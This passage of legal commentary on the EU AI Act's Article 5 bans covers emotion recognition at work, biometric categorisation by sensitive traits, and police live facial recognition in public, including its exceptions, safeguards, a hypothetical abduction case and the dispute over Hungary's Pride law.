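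This makes the rules tidier, but the question is still open. Point (f) does not use the defined term, and the legislators may have left it out deliberately. Even the recital gives the Commission only partial support, because the biometric phrase appears in the sentence about discrimination but not in the later sentence calling for the ban. A court that cared most about the imbalance of power could extend the ban to the emails, since an employer can misuse a report on someone's mood whatever data it came from. The Commission's better argument is that the scientific doubts in the recital are about how people express emotions, and that a ban with such large fines should not extend further than its text clearly requires.

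Although point (f) mentions only emotions, the Commission also applies the ban to systems that infer intentions, because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions both.

### Emotions, fatigue and safety

Recital 18's examples of emotions include anger, shame, satisfaction and amusement. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. A haulage company may therefore use a system that alerts tired drivers to take a break. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, although the Commission would let it track its customers' anger.

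Detecting an expression can be hard to separate from inferring an emotion. According to the Commission, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera but may not conclude from the smiles that they are happy. Stress is even harder to classify, because it has physical signs but is also something people feel. The Commission treats general monitoring of stress at work as banned. It makes an exception where stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, for example among people who handle dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge their performance.

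That example depends on the exception for medical and safety reasons. The article's wording is fairly open, but in recital 44 the legislators refer to systems marketed "strictly" for those reasons and give therapeutic use as an example. The Commission builds on this:

- therapeutic systems must be medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements;
- safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud;
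- any use must be necessary and proportionate, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose.

Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions qualifies as a medical reason, but in the Commission's view, detecting burnout or depression among staff does not. An employer could fairly object that depression is an illness, so looking for it is a medical reason in the ordinary sense. The word "strictly" supports the Commission's view, because an employer who learns that someone is depressed may be tempted to use the information for other purposes.

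The Commission's Guidelines would let a call centre use emotion recognition to train its employees if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect anyone's promotion. Neither the article nor the recital contains this exception. Allowing it makes sense if the only concern is how employers use their power, but a company that relies on it has only the Guidelines as support.

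### Inferring sensitive traits

In Recital 30, the European Union's legislators state that biometric categorisation systems should be prohibited if they use data such as a face or fingerprint to deduce certain traits, but they don't explain why. The Commission gives discrimination as the reason, with the example of a business that denies someone a service because a system has assigned them to a race.

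The recital and point (g) list the same traits: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. The GDPR also gives special protection to genetic data and to data about health and ethnic origin, but the list omits these, along with disability, age and sex. Software that guesses from a person's face that they have an illness therefore falls outside point (g), although the Commission notes that categorising people by other protected traits is high-risk. A court might well treat ethnicity as part of race, but the legislators could have avoided the doubt by naming it.

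In the Commission's examples, whether a system is banned depends heavily on its aim. The Commission would ban software that claims to deduce someone's race from their voice, or their religion from their face or tattoos. The ban should apply even if the software does not work, so that a provider cannot escape it by admitting this. But the Commission would allow a system that sorts people by skin colour. The distinction is narrow, since a deployer could easily treat skin colour as a stand-in for race.

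Other limits come from the article and the Act's definitions. Point (g) applies only to systems that categorise people "individually", a word missing from the recital. The definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are a technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers see how a product would look on their face. A social media company could not use this exclusion to guess users' politics from their photos and send them targeted messages, because its service has no technical need to do so.

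The exclusion for labelling datasets is more difficult. Under recital 30, the ban should not cover lawful labelling, filtering or categorisation of biometric datasets acquired in line with the law, "such as the sorting of images according to hair colour or eye colour". But hair and eye colour are not on the list of banned traits, so sorting images by them would usually be lawful without any exclusion. The Commission gives a more useful example. Developers may need to label images by protected traits to check that a system's training data represents every group fairly. That labelling serves to improve the dataset rather than to find out something about a particular person, which seems the most sensible place to draw the line.

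### Do the police have a wider exemption?

Point (g) exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets from its ban, but the legislators end it with the awkward phrase "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The grammar allows a police force to read this as a separate exemption, which would not require a lawfully acquired dataset and would let officers sort people by race or religion.

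In recital 30, law enforcement is only an example of where sorting images might be useful, and the conditions about lawfulness apply to everyone. The Commission follows the recital in describing the exclusion as covering labelling and filtering, "including in the area of law enforcement". In its examples, police may filter a collection of suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to help identify victims, or compare the markings on abusers' hands. The Commission does not explain what the separate word "categorising" adds.

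Other recitals favour the narrower reading. Recital 3 refers to the Act's restrictions on biometric categorisation for law enforcement. Recitals 40 and 41 release Ireland and Denmark from point (g) to the extent that it applies to the use of biometric categorisation systems in police and judicial cooperation. If the closing words of point (g) exempted all police categorisation, there would be nothing in that field to release them from. The article's wording also supports this reading, because the ban covers categorising "natural persons", such as people walking past a camera, while the exemption covers categorising "biometric data", such as a set of seized images.

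A court could therefore use recital 30 to choose between two meanings of an unclear phrase, much as the Court of Justice used a recital in *SCHUFA*. The police would gain some freedom to organise evidence, but no general permission to infer people's race or beliefs. Until a court decides, a police force that ran such a system on footage of a demonstration would take a considerable legal risk. Even if it won on point (g), it would still have to comply with the Law Enforcement Directive's ban on discriminatory profiling.

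## When may police use live facial recognition in public, and why only then?

Article 5(1)(h) bans law enforcement use of real-time remote biometric identification, usually live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Cameras capture the faces of passers-by, software compares them with a database, and officers learn of any match within moments. The ban covers only use, so companies may still develop and sell these systems. The ban takes up ten recitals, far more than any other, mainly because the legislators had to explain when police may still use the technology.

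### Why live identification worried the legislators

Live facial recognition has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one suspect. In recital 32, the legislators' first concern is that this may intrude on the private life of "a large part of the population". As with face scraping, the feeling of being watched may also keep people away from demonstrations, even if officers never act on the footage.

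The legislators also worried about errors, especially those that fall more heavily on people of a particular age, ethnicity, race or sex, or on disabled people. Even with a low error rate, false alerts can outnumber correct ones in a crowd. If 50,000 people pass through a station while police search for one man, and the software wrongly matches one person in 10,000, it will produce about five false alerts and at most one correct one. Because the system works live, officers have little time to check an alert before they stop someone.

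Live systems that police piloted in London did much worse and were accurate only about 19% of the time, according to *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. Better software would reduce such mistakes, but it would hardly reassure demonstrators, because it would make them easier to recognise.

### What counts as live use in a public place?

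The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the ban applies only if a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Under recital 17, which explains "real time", adding "minor delays" does not avoid the ban. Under recital 19, a place can be publicly accessible even if it is privately owned or visitors need a ticket, so shops, stadiums and trains count. Prisons, border control areas, staff-only offices and online spaces do not count. As an example of a banned use, the Bundesnetzagentur describes police installing mobile cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people.

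### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
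- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if that offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Recital 33 justifies these exceptions on the grounds that the public interest outweighs the risks. The list is exhaustive, so police cannot add a fourth purpose, even one that seems equally worthy.

The recital describes missing people as a kind of crime victim, but the article lists them separately, so under the article police do not have to show that a missing person is the victim of a crime. In some countries, searching for missing people is an administrative task rather than a criminal investigation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's Guidelines treat those searches as outside the ban altogether and subject to the GDPR instead.

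The list of offences in Annex II comes from the law on the European arrest warrant, under which one member state hands over a suspect to another. For 32 categories of offence, the first state does not check whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law if the maximum sentence in the requesting state is at least three years. The Commission's 2021 proposal reused the list and the three-year threshold. Parliament and the Council kept 16 of the categories and raised the threshold to four years.

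The legislators kept offences such as murder, rape, terrorism, kidnapping, armed robbery and drug trafficking on the list, and removed others such as fraud, corruption, money laundering, forgery and computer crime. In recital 33, they explain that live identification is more likely to be necessary and proportionate for some offences than for others, and that the likely harm also differs. Removing forgery makes sense, since police rarely need to pick a forger out of a crowd. It is less clear why the legislators kept environmental crime but removed arson, and they do not justify each choice.

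The four-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence a suspect is likely to receive. Because national law sets that maximum, the same conduct may qualify in one member state but not in another.

### The safeguards

Meeting an exception is not enough. Recitals 34 to 37 and Article 5(2) to (7) add further conditions:

1. **National law.** The member state must have expressly permitted live identification in detailed rules, and must notify the Commission of them within 30 days of adopting them. It may permit all three purposes, some of them or none.
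2. **Impact assessment.** The police force must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including whom the system will affect, how often officers will use it and who will oversee it.
3. **Registration.** The force must register the system in an EU database.
4. **Authorisation.** A court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must approve each use in advance.
5. **Limits.** The time, the area and the people concerned must not exceed what is strictly necessary, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual".
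6. **Notification and reports.** Police must notify each use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and to the data protection authority. Both send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes its own.

A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog warns that the word "targeted" could cover people whom police have singled out but do not formally suspect of anything. In its summary of the Guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum says the single-target limit does not apply to terrorist threats. Article 5(2) contains no such exception, though the wish for flexibility is understandable because police may not know who is planning an attack.

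Article 5(3) also forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, solely on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that two trained people must separately confirm each match. That rule, in Article 14(5), is one of the postponed high-risk requirements, and national law may exempt police from it where it would be disproportionate.

### An abducted child at a railway station

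Suppose a witness sees a man force a seven-year-old girl into a taxi at four o'clock on a Friday. The driver tells police he dropped them off at the city's main station. The girl's parents supply a recent photo, but nobody knows who the man is. The police want to connect the station's cameras to facial recognition software.

If the country has never passed an enabling law, police may not use live facial recognition in public, and no judge can authorise it. If the country does allow live searches for abduction victims, the first exception applies, because the missing girl is a specific victim. The force completed its impact assessment and registered the system months ago, which was wise, since nobody can write a proper assessment while a child is missing.

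The judge should ask whether officers at the exits could find her just as well. If not, a reasonable order might cover only this station, until the last train that night, with a database containing only the girl's photo. The police may not add wanted burglars to the database just because the cameras are already running. If they learn who the man is, they can ask to search for him too under the third exception, because kidnapping is in Annex II. They would need to check that the offence carries a long enough maximum sentence and that national law also permits this purpose.

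The software will still scan the face of every traveller who passes a camera, because the limit on people restricts only whom it can recognise.

When the software reports a match, an officer compares the image with the photo and approaches the child. The officer may not arrest the man beside her based on the match alone, since she might be a different girl travelling with her uncle. Afterwards, the force notifies the two authorities.

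Suppose a train leaves in fifteen minutes and the police cannot reach a judge. They may start using facial recognition immediately, but they must request authorisation without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. A force that can reach the judge after an hour should do so then rather than wait the full 24 hours. Police may also register the system late in an urgent case, but Article 5 does not let them skip the impact assessment.

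If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The Act sets a deadline for the police's request but no deadline for the judge's decision, so the search may be over before anyone outside the police has reviewed it.

Several details that would matter in such a case are only in the recitals.

| Issue | Article 5 | Only in the recitals |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to life | The threat must be specific, substantial and imminent | It can result from serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as basic supplies (33) |
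| The database | No express rule on its contents | It must be appropriate for each use (34) |
| Urgent use | A "duly justified situation of urgency" | Prior authorisation must be "effectively and objectively impossible", and police must keep the use to an absolute minimum (35) |
| Deletion after a refusal | All the data, results and outputs | Police may keep input that they lawfully acquired under other law (35) |

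Most of these additions explain the article or make it stricter. The one about deletion helps the police, because it would let them keep ordinary station footage they had lawfully obtained for the investigation. A court could reasonably accept it, since the article seems aimed at data from the unauthorised use. The recital would not justify keeping the list of matches.

### What falls outside the ban?

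Recital 33 lets police keep checking people's identity in person. An officer does not need to ask a court before using a database to identify someone who refuses to give a name or cannot give one after an accident. The article does not mention these checks, but allowing them fits the Act's definitions fairly well, because an officer checking one person face to face is not scanning a crowd from a distance.

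The ban also does not cover later analysis of recordings. Police who run footage of last week's robbery through facial recognition software are using a high-risk system, for which the Act has separate rules on authorisation and targeting. The Act distinguishes this from live use by a "significant delay" but sets no minimum length for that delay.

Under recitals 38 and 39, data protection law instead governs uses for purposes other than law enforcement. A supermarket that scans customers for known shoplifters on its own behalf therefore needs no authorisation under Article 5, but the scan must fit one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions for biometric data. If the supermarket ran the search on behalf of the police, point (h) would apply. The legislators note that data protection authorities have already prohibited some uses outside law enforcement. The prohibition on such uses is in the GDPR and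 has exceptions, so EDRi overstates it by describing all use by anyone other than police as already prohibited by the AI Act.

The national security exclusion is the most worrying. The legislators justify it in recital 24 on the ground that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not who uses it, so it can cover a police force or a private contractor. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports on an investigation into the exemptions, including the fear that police could invoke national security to watch climate protests. Recital 24 partly addresses this fear, because an excluded system comes under the Act if police use it for "law enforcement or public security purposes", and keeping order at a march is normally public security. But police who claim the exclusion don't have to notify anyone under Article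 5, so outsiders may never learn of the use.

### Why the ban overrides police data protection law

Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive allows police to process biometric data where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data the person has manifestly made public. Without a further rule, police might argue that one of these grounds allowed live facial recognition outside the three exceptions.

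Under recital 38, police cannot avoid the ban by relying on a broader permission elsewhere. The recital describes point (h) as *lex specialis*, a specific rule that takes precedence over a general one. The article does not use the term, and recital 10 says the Act is not meant to affect existing data protection law. The conclusion is still sound, because the ban would achieve little if police could avoid it that way.

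Recital 38 makes clear that the AI Act does not give police a legal basis for processing personal data, so they need one in national law. Verfassungsblog points out that some countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had copied Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive into their own law without special rules for police. That would not satisfy Article 5(5) of the AI Act, which requires detailed rules on requesting, issuing and supervising authorisations.

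Ireland and Denmark are partly exempt because of the Act's legal basis. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and rules made under that power bind every member state. The restrictions on police use of AI rest on the EU's power over data protection, and protocols to the EU treaties give the two countries special positions where that power is used for police and criminal justice cooperation. Under Recitals 40 and 41, they are therefore not bound by point (h), the safeguards in Article 5(2) to (6) or the police aspects of two other bans, including the ban on crime prediction. Ireland's exemption applies only where it has not joined the underlying form of cooperation, while Denmark's has no such condition. The ban on scraping faces binds both countries.

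### National laws and the dispute over Hungary

In May 2024, EDRi wrote that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, but that may have changed by late 2026. Governments must notify the Commission of laws that allow it, but Article 5 does not require the Commission to publish a list of them, so anyone who wants to know what police may do in a particular country has to look for that country's law.

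Hungary passed the most disputed law in March 2025, when its parliament, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, allowed police to ban events such as Pride marches for showing homosexuality to minors. People who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, and police could use facial recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence, according to eucrim's *Hungary*, a survey of rule-of-law developments.

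Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary's plan to use facial recognition was illegal. But a Commission spokesperson said its legality depended on whether the police used live or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

If the recognition was live, Hungary had a very weak case. Attending a banned march is not in Annex II, and a €500 fine is far below the four-year prison threshold. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, made the same point about minor offences. A government cannot escape EU rules just by choosing a milder label, so it would not have helped Hungary to argue that a petty offence is not a crime and that the police were therefore not engaged in law enforcement. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental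 freedoms in Hungary* also rejects that argument.

The harder issue is whether Hungary's system counts as real-time. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition* treats it as such, and so does ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), which called for infringement proceedings. Recital 17 supports that reading if police compare images during a march, even with a short delay, but not if an officer uploads the footage days later to decide whom to fine. The later use could deter people from marching just as effectively.

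In April 2026 Orbán lost power, and the Court of Justice ruled against the content restrictions on which the assembly ban relied. ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice* reports that the Court also found a breach of data protection law, but the case dates from 2022 and so did not concern Hungary's later rule on facial recognition. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that the rule was still in force in June 2026, when six organisations asked for its repeal. They also asked for a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology.

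On 13 October, the new parliament removed the specific ban on LGBTQ+ content from the child protection law, Boland (2026) reports in *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years*. In November, the government opened a consultation on a policing bill. The measures Bódog (2026) lists in *Társadalmi egyeztetés kezdődik, mindenki elmondhatja, hogy mit gondol az új rendészeti törvénycsomagról* include keeping recordings of police actions for 60 days instead of 30, but none changes the rules on facial recognition. The main ground for banning Pride has therefore gone, while the power to use facial recognition for petty offences may well remain.

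### Should the ban have been complete?

In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on AI that recognises people's features in public spaces. Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023 but dropped it in the December deal, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. EDRi argues that scanning everyone in a public place treats them all as suspects and can never be strictly necessary and proportionate. It also fears that the exceptions will legitimise a practice that no member state had openly permitted.

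The governments that wanted exceptions, led by France according to the investigation that Biometric Update describes, had examples that were easier to argue from. Finding a missing person, stopping a terrorist and locating someone suspected of a serious crime are all urgent, and searching recordings the next morning may be too late. In the station case, a complete ban would protect thousands of travellers from a brief scan, but police might not find the child.

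That comparison favours the governments if police use the system rarely and switch it off afterwards. The case for a full ban is stronger once the cameras and software are permanently in place. People walking past cannot tell whether a judge has authorised a search that day, so they can feel the constant surveillance described in recital 32 even when the system is off. Article 5 restricts each use of the system but not the number of cameras a city may equip for it.

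The compromise leaves much of the decision to national parliaments. A parliament that wants a full ban on police use can decline to pass an enabling law, and Article 5(5) allows stricter national rules. In 2024, EDRi saw strong signs of support in Austria and Germany for removing the exceptions.
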